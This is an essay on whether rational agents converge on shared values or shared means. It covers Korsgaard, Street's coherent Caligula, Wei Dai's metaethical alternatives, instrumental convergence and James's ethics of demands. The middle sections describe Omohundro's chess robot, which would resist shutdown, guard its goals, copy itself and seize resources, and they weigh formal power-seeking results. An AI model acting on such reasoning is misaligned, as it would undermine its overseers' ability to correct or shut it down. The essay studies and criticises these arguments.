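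Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need the general assumption, only two similarities between other people and one's future self. First, an agent can directly exercise only her own present capacities, but she can affect both her own future capacities and those of others. Second, she depends on both her past self and other people for what she needs in order to think and act. For example, a woman who misleads a medical student may one day be his patient and suffer from his ignorance. Anyone might come to depend on anyone else, however unlikely that is. So according to Lindeman, an agent has done everything she can to protect her own capacities only if she wants to help, and not hinder, everyone.

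This argument has at least two weaknesses. It seems to show only that other people's capacities are useful to the agent, which would make her concern for them instrumental, but Smith needs ideal agents to have this concern for its own sake. The argument also relies on remote possibilities, and these don't all favour helping. If the woman has to prepare for every possible future, she has to prepare for the medical student saving her life, but also for him trying to poison her, in which case his ignorance might save her.

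Even if the argument succeeded, ideal agents would not share many goals. Davis notes that the reasons it gives concern people's rational capacities, not their well-being. Ben's joint pain would therefore matter only because it makes it harder for him to think or to get what he wants. Helping can also conflict with not interfering. Davis has heard that he would understand the world better if he learned some econometrics, but he strongly desires not to spend his summers on it. Someone who made him study would improve one of his capacities by interfering with another. Davis argues that in such conflicts, not interfering is usually more important.

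The desire not to interfere that Smith describes would not settle the quarrel over the thermostat either. It protects people's attempts to get what they want only if they can succeed without interfering with other desires. Ben wants the room at 24 °C and Ann wants it at 18 °C, so neither can succeed without frustrating the other, and the desire protects neither of them. Smith accepts that his argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons very vague, that people will need social rules to make them more precise, and that ideal agents may live in very different ways.

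*A Reason to Know* (2023), also by Leffler, proposes a still thinner universal desire. It argues that even theories that base all reasons on desires imply that everyone shares one desire, which gives everyone a reason to know their surroundings. Ann and Ben could both act on this reason by looking at the same thermometer.

### Valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard tries to reach everyone's interests by a different route, which starts with the values a person already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) illustrates it with a man named Guy, who values himself as a music teacher, an American citizen and Robert's best friend. Korsgaard calls such descriptions practical identities. They give Guy obligations to his pupils, his fellow citizens and Robert. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

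1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether they have a reason to act on it.
2. They answer by relying on a practical identity, such as being a teacher.
3. An identity gives them reasons only if they endorse it on reflection.
4. In endorsing it, they treat their own rational choice as something that can make their ends valuable. So they must value their humanity, meaning their capacity for rational choice.
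5. Other people have the same capacity, so it would be incoherent not to value humanity in them too.

Critics of the fourth step point out that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. A vaccine, for example, is valuable only because a disease exists, but this doesn't make the disease valuable. Likewise, the value of Guy's ends might depend on his capacity to choose, even if that capacity had no value. Korsgaard replies that valuing humanity is part of what makes someone an agent. This reply depends on constitutivism, so she has to answer the shmagency objection.

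The fifth step raises the same problem as Smith's step from oneself to others. Ann might value her own capacity to choose because it is the source of *her* ends. She can admit that Ben has the same capacity and conclude that he should value *his*. She treats the two cases alike, because she applies to both the principle that each person should value his or her own humanity.

Korsgaard needs to show that reasons can't be private in this way. According to Ferrero's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), she holds that reasons must be public, meaning that all other rational agents could accept them. But "accept" could mean two things. If it means that everyone can recognise Ann's reason as a reason *for Ann*, Ben can do that and still turn the dial up. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without having any reason herself to help.

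If "accept" means that Ann's reason must also be a reason for Ben, they share their reasons, and each would have to take both people's wishes into account. Korsgaard wants this conclusion, but it is very close to what the fifth step was supposed to prove, so she needs a separate argument for it.

In her later work, she argues that people have to make themselves into unified agents. If someone simply acted on her strongest impulse, her actions would just happen in her, and she would not be their author. To be their author, she has to act on principles that she could will as universal laws. But a universal law can still give each person a different end, because it can contain a pronoun, as in "Everyone should look after their own comfort." Ann could organise her whole life around that law. Unity may require her to apply the same principle tomorrow as she does today, but it doesn't obviously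 require her to share Ben's ends.

Korsgaard gives the example of a member of the Mafia. She thinks no universal principle could justify the way he lives, so he fails as a rational agent and doesn't really govern himself. Yet a mafioso might be loyal to his friends, plan years ahead, and turn down tempting offers that conflict with his code. If he isn't unified enough to be an agent, it is hard to believe most honest people are.

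Onora O'Neill defends a more modest Kantian view. She argues that reasoning must be something others can follow, because human beings depend on one another and have no instinct to coordinate their actions. No group of agents could all choose to live by a principle that aims to destroy the agency of some of its members. O'Neill thinks this rules out principles of harm, coercion and deception. Her argument explains well why a group could not adopt such principles as its common rules, but it works less well against someone with no interest in finding common rules, such as a tyrant.

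### The coherent Caligula

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that values don't exist independently of people who value things. But she denies that valuing something commits a person to any particular value, such as the value of humanity. If we know only that someone values something, we can infer that he should take the means to it and avoid contradicting himself, but we can't infer what he should value. On Street's view, what he should value depends on the values he happens to start with, and two people with different starting points may have different reasons even if neither makes a mistake.

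Street applies this view even to an imagined, ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. He values torturing people for fun, and this fits perfectly with everything else he values. Street accepts that he has reasons to torture people. On her view, people who value his victims' lives also have reasons to stop him, and neither he nor they are mistaken.

Caligula would also show why Smith couldn't treat every preference as a taste. A person who regards cruelty as a matter of taste might say, "If I enjoyed torture, I would want myself to torture people." But Gibbard wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want cruelty. If both he and Caligula could be fully rational, then fully rational agents don't all share ideals.

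A Kantian would reply that Caligula is not coherent. When he chooses to torture people, he assumes that his choosing it makes it worth doing, so he values his own humanity. His victims have humanity too, so he contradicts himself by treating theirs as worthless. But this reply relies on Korsgaard's fifth step, and Caligula can answer it as Ann would. He values his choices because they are his, and he isn't surprised that his victims value theirs. If the Kantian adds that his victims could never accept his principle, Caligula can agree without contradicting himself.

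Smith might say that Caligula depends on other people for his knowledge. Courtiers who are afraid of torture will tell him what he wants to hear, so he will understand his empire poorly. This is a good reason for a real tyrant to be less cruel, but a more careful tyrant could protect his informants and still torture other people.

Caligula might still enjoy torture even if he fully imagined what his victims feel. Someone who tortures people for fun may already be imagining their pain vividly, because their pain is what he enjoys. Fully imagining what others feel might change someone who is merely careless about them.

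Many people cannot believe that Caligula has any reason to torture someone. They may also worry that if their own values depend on where they started, those values have no real authority. Street responds by comparing values with love. A father loves his daughter only because he happened to have her, and this does not make his love any weaker. Michael Bratman objected that this explains how strongly love moves people, not whether it has authority over them. The objection is fair, but Street could reply that nothing outside a person's own values could give those values the further authority Bratman has in mind.

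A fully rational Caligula seems possible until someone finds a contradiction in his values without assuming that he must care about other people. If he is possible, then fully rational agents would not all want the same things.

### Between full agreement and none

Reflection may still change some people's desires. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes several positions between universal agreement and the absence of any standard. He finds them all plausible and does not choose between them.

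| | Which facts there are | What agents would want after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts about what everyone should want, which most intelligent beings discover and act on | Mostly the same things |
| 2 | Facts about what everyone should want, which move only part of each mind | Some shared moral values, along with values of their own |
| 3 | Facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and intuitions into consistent preferences | Different things, reached by the right method |
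| 4 | Facts about what is rational, but none about how to become rational | Different things, but each person's reflection settles on an answer |
| 5 | The same facts as in 4 | No settled answer, even for one person |
| 6 | No facts about what anyone should want, or even about what is rational | Nothing that counts as the rational result |

Smith's current view leads to a similar result to Wei Dai's second alternative, since ideal agents share two desires and differ in others. But he thinks they differ because rationality leaves people free to live as they like, whereas in Wei Dai's version their minds reach a compromise between moral and other motives. Street's view is closest to the fourth alternative, at least if each person's starting values lead to a single coherent result.

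The fourth and fifth alternatives differ on whether idealisation would give each person a single stable set of preferences. Suppose that Ann would settle on 18 °C however she thought about it, and Ben on 24 °C. Then each has a stable preference, though the two preferences differ. Now suppose that Ann would settle on 18 °C if she thought first about her sleep, but on 22 °C if she thought first about Ben's joints. Then there is no single answer to what a fully rational Ann would want. Wei Dai suggests that even drinking a cup of coffee beforehand might change the result. Before asking whether all fully rational agents would want the same things, we would need to know that each would reach the same preferences however she reasoned.

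In 2025 a reader commented that the fifth alternative seemed especially relevant to worries about how well AI systems would do philosophy. If people's conclusions depend on the order they encounter arguments in, a person or program that chooses the order could influence what they come to value.

Another reader suggested that most *humans* might come to have similar values, even if intelligent beings in general would not. This is more plausible than universal agreement, because humans have similar bodies and a common evolutionary history. But such agreement would not show that the values were rational for everyone. As someone on the list pointed out, evolution could give intelligent beings similar preferences even if there were no facts about what they should prefer.

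Experiments could help decide between the fourth and fifth alternatives. Researchers could give people the same facts and arguments in different orders, and check over months or years whether the differences in their values went away. If the differences disappeared, this would be some evidence that each person's reflection settles. To find out whether different people converge, researchers could look for the kind of historical case that Sobel describes, or arrange long discussions between people from very different cultures and record what changed their minds.

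Such studies would only cover people, who are never fully informed or perfectly coherent. They could not show that every possible rational agent would agree, because no sample includes every possible agent. A single coherent Caligula would refute the claim of universal agreement, but if someone like him appeared, his critics could always say that he had overlooked a fact. To answer him convincingly, they would have to identify the fact or derive a contradiction from what he already values.

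## Means that nearly every goal requires

Caligula and a devoted doctor want opposite things for the people around them, but both need food, information and helpers. If nearly every goal required the same means, nearly every agent would want those means, though not for their own sake.

Thomas Hobbes held a view like this in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651). He denied that human beings have a final aim or greatest good of the kind ancient philosophers described. He thought happiness is a continual movement of desire from one object to the next. Yet he also attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

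Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means to some future apparent good, whatever that good is. These means include money, friends and reputation. He thought a person might be content with moderate power but could not be sure of keeping it without acquiring more. For example, a farmer with enough land may want a wall to protect it, and then the hill that overlooks the wall.

This common desire does not unite people. In the same chapter, Hobbes says that competition for riches, honour and command leads to war, because each competitor can get what he wants by killing or subduing the other. But he adds that the desire for comfort and the fear of death incline people to obey a common power. Peace is also a means to most ends, and one person can enjoy it without taking it from another, which is not true of command.

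John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else he or she wants. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions of self-respect. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or what they would value. They could not favour their own religion, since they would not know what it was. But they could still prefer more liberty to less, because they would need it whether they turned out to be religious or not.

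Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods do not serve all ways of life equally well. A monk can give away money he doesn't want, so the right to it does him little harm. But someone who thinks a good life requires a whole village to worship together loses something when the neighbours use their liberty to stop. Rawls later described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. This account is easier to defend, but it no longer relies only on what rational people want, because it assumes a moral ideal of citizenship. Alan Gewirth's list of "necessary goods" is shorter, containing just freedom and well-being, because he includes only what anyone needs to act successfully.

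### The chess robot

Hobbes and Rawls wrote about people, but Omohundro (2008) extended the idea to any system that pursues goals, beginning with a robot built to play chess. He argued that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Nobody would need to program these tendencies into the robot. Suppose it wants only to win at chess. It will win no games while it is switched off, and it will win fewer if someone changes its goal to winning at draughts. With more computing power, it could examine more moves. It therefore has reasons to stay on, keep its goal and get more computing power. A robot that wanted to calculate the digits of pi would have similar reasons.

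*Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), an abstract that Omohundro posted on his website, lists the drives in the order he derived them. Goal-seeking systems will try to understand and improve themselves, and then to express their goals as utility functions. Almost all of them will protect those functions from modification and their measurements of success from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

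His later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains the drive for efficiency. The chess robot has to discover a better way of searching for moves only once, but benefits from it for the rest of its working life, so it should look for improvements early. If others have resources the robot could use, it has a motive to get them by trade, but also by manipulation, theft or murder.

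Hull used the word "drive" for the state that a bodily need produces, but Omohundro uses it for a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates the difference with people's tendency to fill out income tax forms every year, which is a drive in Omohundro's sense even though no bodily disturbance causes it. Omohundro's drives come from an agent's goals, whatever those goals are, whereas happiness or relief from need was supposed to be a motive beneath the goals.

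### Two doors

A small model shows what agents have in common when they share a means. Each agent must go through one of two doors. The first leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and the second leads only to C. Suppose each outcome is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, and agents care only about which outcome they get.

Out of 300 agents, we should expect about 100 to want A most, 100 to want B and 100 to want C. The first two groups, two thirds of all the agents, take the first door. Once inside, half of them choose A and half choose B, so someone who sees them take the same door can't conclude that they have the same goal.

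If we put more outcomes behind the first door, more agents take it, but any two of them are less likely to want the same thing:

| Outcomes behind the first door | Outcomes behind the second door | Agents who take the first door | Chance that two of them want the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 11% |

A means that serves many different goals is popular because people with different goals can all use it, so its popularity is poor evidence that they share an end. Almost everyone wants money, for example, but we can infer very little about what a stranger would buy from the fact that she wants it.

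The agents still have some reason to cooperate. If the first door jammed, those who wanted A and those who wanted B could repair it together. If Ann and Ben's thermostat broke, both would pay to have it fixed, even though they would still disagree about how to set it.

The result also depends on the first door reducing an agent's utility by no more than the second does. Suppose an agent's utility for each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and going through the first door reduces utility by 0.2. The share of agents who take it falls from 67% to about 47%, because some agents who like A or B best prefer it to the outcome behind the second door by less than 0.2.

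### Goals chosen at random

The two-door model assumes that agents' goals are random and that one door leads to more outcomes than the other. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examined how much follows from random goals alone. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had developed Omohundro's idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which says that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, including survival, keeping their present goals, and acquiring resources.

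Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we have no reason to expect one state of the world to satisfy her more than another, and that we can't infer how much she likes one state from how much she likes others. Under these assumptions, if she faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one act is seizing a gold mine and the other is sitting still, because she might want to sit still.

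When there are three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, at least if her desires follow a normal distribution. She values a gamble at the average of the values she places on its outcomes, and averages tend to be near the middle. A guaranteed outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad by her standards, so it is more often the best option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

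Choices made in stages produce a clearer pattern. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a one in ten chance that she wants the first one most, and so a nine in ten chance that she waits. This is the same case as the last row of the table, where waiting corresponds to the door that leads to nine outcomes.

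The same reasoning suggests that Sia will usually keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or acquire new desires that will make her choose *a*. She could end up with *a* and her old desires, *b* and her old desires, or *a* and her new desires. If each is equally likely to be the one she wants most, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

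There are exceptions, such as an agent that achieves its goal by repeatedly giving it up. Gallow describes one that wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Each time it presses that button, it comes to want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand button changes its goal back.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to one of its goals. This seems right about someone who stops caring about chess. It is less convincing about someone who wants to win tomorrow's game but tonight takes a pill that will make her indifferent to it by morning. She has the goal when she takes the pill, and taking it makes her less likely to win.

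Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or better cognition. He also showed that a bias towards more choices can favour dangerous options. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with Russian roulette, because that is the only way to reach the later choices.

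One of Gallow's criticisms, which applies to people too, is that something can be useful to *have* without being worth *pursuing*. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that these arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, we have to specify the alternative we are comparing against. Earning money may help a novelist more than lying in bed would, but less than writing would.

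A reader objected online that none of Gallow's examples involved anything like acquiring resources. Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision an agent might face, not about one particular decision. This makes his results general but limits what they can predict. Random desires do not favour resources in every possible decision, but in many real decisions money works like the first door because it can buy many different things. We have to know this fact about the agents' world to predict that they will seek money.

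### What counts as more power

If an agent's power is its ability to achieve its own ends, power is obviously useful to it, but we cannot tell what would give it power until we know its ends. To avoid this dependence, Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility and that their utility functions are random. He also assumes that no outcome is more likely to be a favourite than any other, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that agents are not indifferent to everything. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose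 it. The agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

These results support some items on Omohundro's list. A dead agent cannot affect what happens, whereas a living one can get roughly the same result by doing nothing and usually has other options too. Free information never leaves an agent with fewer lotteries to choose from, since it can always act as it would have without the information. But in practice, nearly every choice rules something out. A woman who trains as a surgeon gains many options, but she uses up years in which she might have become a violinist.

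Tarsney also proves that his assumptions do not rank every pair of situations by power. For example, they do not rank two restaurants that each offer four dishes. The first lets a diner rule out one dish and serves her one of the other three at random. The second lets her name a dish, then serves her that dish half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. A similar example exists for any number of outcomes that is three or more.

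A diner who likes everything except liver gets a good meal every time at the first restaurant, but only five times in six at the second. A diner who likes only lobster gets it one time in three at the first and half the time at the second. The restaurants give diners different kinds of control, and we can't say which would attract more diners unless we know something about their tastes.

This problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can always get its favourite outcome, so any agent that maximises expected utility would like having that power at least as much as being in any other situation. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the theory would predict more about future AI systems with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the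 most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

### Counting outcomes and counting costs

Other researchers have tried to prove similar results by counting the options an agent has left. Turner and colleagues (2021) considered agents that earn a reward for each state they visit. They showed that however the rewards are assigned, under most ways of swapping them between states, the agent does better by moving to where it has more options. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so under most reward assignments it does better by avoiding shutdown.

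Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests this reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. By this reasoning, we could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, we should not predict its behaviour by counting states.

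The two-door model has the same weakness. Suppose we divide C into three outcomes, with a red, blue or green carpet. If all five outcomes are equally likely to be an agent's favourite, three fifths of agents take the second door. But most agents don't care that much about carpets. The original answer of two thirds depends on A, B and C being the right way to divide the outcomes, and we can't determine from the model whether they are.

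Thorstad also argues that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict that an agent will seek power *regardless of the consequences*, we would have to know that it has no such concerns. To express ignorance about what an agent wants, Tarsney assumes that its goals are random. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and human goals certainly are not random.

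### Power for whom?

Even if every agent seeks power, they may not all seek it for the same agent. Tarsney points out that one agent can have power, as he defines it, without anyone else having less. He imagines a group of people ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each then has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could have the power to get mushrooms only if nobody else had the power to stop it.

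An exchange in 2008 was about this difference. Roko Mijic, a mathematics student who wrote a blog about ethics, had noticed that very different values seem to lead to similar policies. A society that wanted as many red-haired people as possible would need progress in science and engineering, and so would one that wanted as many prayers to Zeus as possible. Progress requires knowledge and creativity. Roko thought it also requires some personal freedom and a diversity of views, since nobody can predict where creative ideas will come from. He called such things universal instrumental values. He proposed that people should value for their own sake whatever most agents would pursue as a means, and he thought this would make ethics more objective.

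Carl Shulman replied with an example of two agents, one that wants as much suffering as possible and one that wants as much pleasure as possible. Both value the capabilities that Omohundro described, but each wants them for agents with goals like its own. Each might even prefer agents in general to have fewer capabilities, if that would help it achieve its goal.

Roko replied that he had been ambiguous, and that he meant a very large set of agents would reach the same conclusion about the right thing to do if we considered each agent in isolation. This claim is easier to defend, but it no longer provides the agreement between agents that an ethical theory would need. Alone, each agent concludes "I should become more capable," but when the two meet, the lover of suffering wants the lover of pleasure to be weak. Their desires are indexical, since each wants capability for itself, just as each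 of the two kings wants Milan for himself.

In August 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection, which would apply even if there were only one agent. He argued that being useful for many goals doesn't make something valuable for its own sake. Driving is useful for buying chocolate and getting to dinner parties, and nearly any agent finds it useful to travel. If that made driving valuable for its own sake, people should drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had included creativity and left out driving because creativity already appealed to him. A commenter suggested a harsher example, that many agents would find it useful to destroy everyone with different goals.

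Yudkowsky also doubted that any action is useful to *every* possible agent, since for any action one could imagine a mind that wanted only to avoid it. Roko could reply that he needed only a large majority, but then he would have to explain why the majority's choice of means should affect anyone's ends. An agent that wants only paperclips would still value travel only when it led to more paperclips, even after learning that most agents find travel useful. Roko cared whether a goal was widespread, but this was one of his own values, and other agents need not share it. He later accepted that this criticism was largely correct.

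Means sometimes become ends. A man who learned to drive to get to work may come to love driving, and a miser may come to love money. But the man values driving for its own sake because he loves it, and he would still value it if everyone else took the train.

A better argument for valuing common means applies to people who don't yet know what their ends should be. A student who has not chosen a career has good reason to learn languages, stay healthy and save some money, because these will help her whatever she decides. But they are still means, and her reason to keep her options open weakens as she makes up her mind. If she went on preparing all her life and never chose anything, she would have means but no end to use them for.

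## Arguments from individual wants to common principles

Agents who want money or freedom for different ends may still agree on rules for pursuing those ends, just as drivers with different destinations keep to the same side of the road. But each would need a reason to accept the rules. William James looked for one in the fact that people make demands, and Alan Gewirth looked for one in what anyone needs in order to act. In John Nash's theory of bargaining, the reason is what people lose if they fail to agree.

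### From demands to obligations

William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), rejected a single common drive. He granted that many human ideals grew out of bodily pleasure and relief from pain, but he did not think these could explain bashfulness, a fear of heights or a passion for mathematics. He saw no more reason to trace all demands to one kind of motive than to expect one law to cover all of physics.

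He still arrived at a single principle. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In a world without minds, nothing would be good or bad.
2. When someone wants a thing, that thing is good for them.
3. Philosophers have proposed many tests of goodness, such as happiness and survival, but the only feature all goods share is that they satisfy a demand.
4. Every demand creates some obligation to satisfy it.
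5. People cannot satisfy every demand, because demands compete for the same time, space and things.
6. So people should satisfy as many demands as they can.

The fourth step is the controversial one. James held that there can be no obligation unless somebody actually makes a claim, and that "there is some obligation wherever there is a claim". Slater, in *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Belief*, points out that one can accept the first statement and reject the second, since a claim may be necessary for an obligation without being sufficient.

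James defended the second statement by asking whether any demand, however slight and however weak the creature making it, ought not to be satisfied for its own sake. "If not," he wrote, "prove why not." The only proof he would accept was a competing demand from another creature. He thought that people who look for a further "validity" that some claims have and others lack are imagining a moral order that exists apart from actual minds, and he called this a superstition.

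If he was right that there is no such order, then nothing ranks Ann's wish for 18 °C above Ben's wish for 24 °C. It might follow that each of them has to take both wishes into account, but it might equally follow that neither person's wish gives the other a reason to act. Ann can lack a reason to dismiss Ben's wish without having a reason to serve it.

William James imagined a universe with a single thinker, whose preferences settle what is good there, and then added a second. If the two are indifferent to each other, the same object may be good by one's standard and bad by the other's, and there is no ground for calling either standard more correct. Each demand is good for its owner, but James did not think obligations arise until someone wants one thinker's ideals to yield to another's. So the fact that each demand is good for whoever makes it does not entail that all demands count for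 everyone. John Stuart Mill made a similar inference in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to all people taken together. Critics replied that it need not be a good to each of them.

James relied partly on people's concern for one another to get from one claim to the other. He thought a universe containing only a rock and two loving souls would have a complete moral life, with real obligations and disappointments. In *William James and Moral Objectivity*, Putnam builds a defence on this picture, although she thinks James slid too easily from desires to demands to obligations. Someone who takes no interest in other people can want rain without anyone having a duty to provide it. On her reading, a desire becomes a claim when one person addresses it to another, and claims oblige people who recognise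 each other as members of a moral community. A member may reject a demand as outrageous but cannot ignore it.

James also wrote that a claim has force only if human hearts respond to it. Slater sees a contradiction, because if a claim binds only those who respond to it, making the claim is not enough to create an obligation. Neil Williams, in *Realism, Individualism, and Pluralism*, avoids the contradiction by distinguishing the creation of an obligation from its power to move anyone. The distinction makes James consistent, but it doesn't explain why a listener who feels nothing has the obligation.

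James also relied on an ideal of the moral philosopher as someone who wants to fit everybody's ideals into one system without favouring their own. A person who has already decided to judge impartially will naturally count every demand, but Ann, at the dial, may not be trying to judge impartially. Williams notes that James offered his rule to philosophers, whom he contrasted with champions of a particular ideal, and suggests that James may not have meant everyone to apply it in daily life.

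Williams suggests three further reasons for taking every demand seriously. A world in which people realise many different values is richer. A demand is also a kind of hypothesis about what is worth having, so an inquirer who ignored some demands might miss something valuable. And because people form much of one another's surroundings, someone whose demands are always ignored may be unable to live by their own values. These are good reasons only for someone who cares about richness, moral knowledge or the person making the demand.

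In *Jamesian Pluralism and Moral Conflict*, Jackman (2005) treats values as something people construct from what they already value. A person living alone could do this by making her own demands consistent. Two people who recognise each other have to find a stable arrangement for their combined demands, and as long as they hold to rival arrangements, neither arrangement is adequate. Jackman accepts that there may be no stable arrangement, or several. Upbringing shapes what people like, so Ann and Ben's household might settle at 18 °C with children who enjoy the cold, or at 24 °C with children who enjoy the warmth. On this view, neither temperature is right yet, but either could become right.

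In *William James on Moral Philosophy and its Regulative Ideals*, Jackman (2019) argues that James was open to the possibility that ethical claims have no objective truth conditions, and that this explains why he turned to God at the end. James thought a fully stable moral system required a divine thinker whose ranking of everyone's demands would be final. He conceded that even if we were sure God existed, we would not know the ranking.

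### Counting demands

Some demands seem to create no obligation, such as Caligula's demand for someone to torture. Lekan, in *Strenuous Moral Living*, makes James's view more plausible by taking him to mean that each demand creates a prima facie obligation, which holds unless something outweighs it. Slater replies that claims and obligations would then not match exactly, as James said they did, because an outweighed claim stops obliging. But an obligation seems able to survive being outweighed. A woman who misses lunch with a friend to help at an accident, for example, still owes the friend an explanation. Even so, the prima facie reading implies that Caligula's wish counts slightly in favour of torture, which many people would deny.

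Even if every demand matters, we need a rule for combining them. Suppose Ben and two guests each have a mild wish for a warm room, and Ann badly wants a cool one. Warmth wins three to one if we count demands, but coolness may win if we weigh them by strength. James wrote that a desire is imperative "to the extent of its amount", which suggests weighing, but he stated his rule in terms of number. The utilities we found for Ann and Ben cannot provide the weights, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Counting demands is no easier, since Ben's wish for a warm room this week could be one demand or seven, one for each night.

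James also called the best act the one that causes "the least sum of dissatisfactions", which is a different rule from satisfying as many demands as possible. Parfit's addictive drug would give each user hundreds of new desires a year and satisfy them all. We should hand it out if we want to satisfy as many demands as possible, but we have no reason to if we want the least dissatisfaction. In another version, James ranked highest the ideals that destroy the fewest other ideals. Slater observes that a rule about ideals can conflict with a rule about desires. For example, a man may want a drink every evening although his ideal is a sober life.

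Putnam agrees with James that goods have no common denominator. She thinks this is why he offers exhortations instead of a standard for settling conflicts.

James compared ethics to physical science, in which people revise their conclusions as results come in. He did not expect philosophers to calculate in advance which laws and customs would cause the least complaint; societies find this out by trying them. He thought slavery, judicial torture and arbitrary royal power had given way to such complaints, and that a philosopher who made a bad mistake would soon hear "the cries of the wounded".

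Williams develops this into a measure of urgency. A demand is urgent if it keeps coming back, with growing intensity, when people suppress it. Other people can observe this, at least in principle, so it is less subjective than how strongly someone feels. But silence is poor evidence that people have what they need, because frightened people complain less and people who have stopped wanting what they cannot get do not complain at all.

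Lekan defends the rule as a second-order principle, which helps settle conflicts between people's ideals without replacing the ideals. A Christian and a Buddhist can both follow it without sharing a goal, by pursuing their own religion in ways that leave room for other people's. They don't need to think about the rule to follow it. Lekan suggests that we might praise Martin Luther's changes to Christianity for making room for more people's good, even if Luther had no such aim.

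Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse object that James's ethics fosters conflict because it overlooks demands to suppress other demands. *A Reply to Aikin and Talisse* answers that a pluralist need not treat every moral belief as equally good and has no obligation to accept the intolerant. Suppose a zealot demands that his neighbours' temple be closed. James's rule counts against him if closing it would frustrate many people and please only him. But if nine people in ten want it closed, counting demands favours closing it, and James would need some other reason to protect the worshippers.

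James himself imagined an even harder case, in which millions of people could be permanently happy on condition that one lost soul, far away, led a life of lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept this happiness. If we count demands, though, the millions easily outnumber the one. A defender of the rule could add everybody's revulsion to the lost soul's side, but if people learned not to mind, the rule would favour the torture.

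### What every agent must claim

Gewirth tried to reach a common principle without assuming that anyone is impartial. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he started from a single agent's point of view and asked what she must accept to avoid contradicting herself. Suppose Ann crosses the room to turn down the heating. According to Gewirth, she is committed to the following:

1. I am acting for a purpose that I value.
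2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them successfully.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought at least not to take them away, which means that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Freedom here means controlling one's actions by unforced and informed choice. Well-being includes life, health, and conditions that make action more effective, such as education. Ann's purpose in the first step can be anything she thinks worth acting for, even if it isn't moral or sensible. Gewirth concluded that every agent must respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency.

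Gewirth claimed that every agent has to accept these rights from his or her own point of view. He did not claim to prove that they exist apart from anybody's point of view. If he was right, Ann could not escape the principle by saying that she doesn't care about Ben, because acting would already have committed her to it.

The fifth step is more persuasive than it may look. Suppose Caligula says that he has a right to freedom because he is emperor, and that his prisoners therefore have no such right. Gewirth would reply that if Caligula lost the throne, he would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so he would still have to claim the right. His claim therefore cannot rest on his being emperor. The same reasoning applies to someone who bases the right on race, sex or intelligence.

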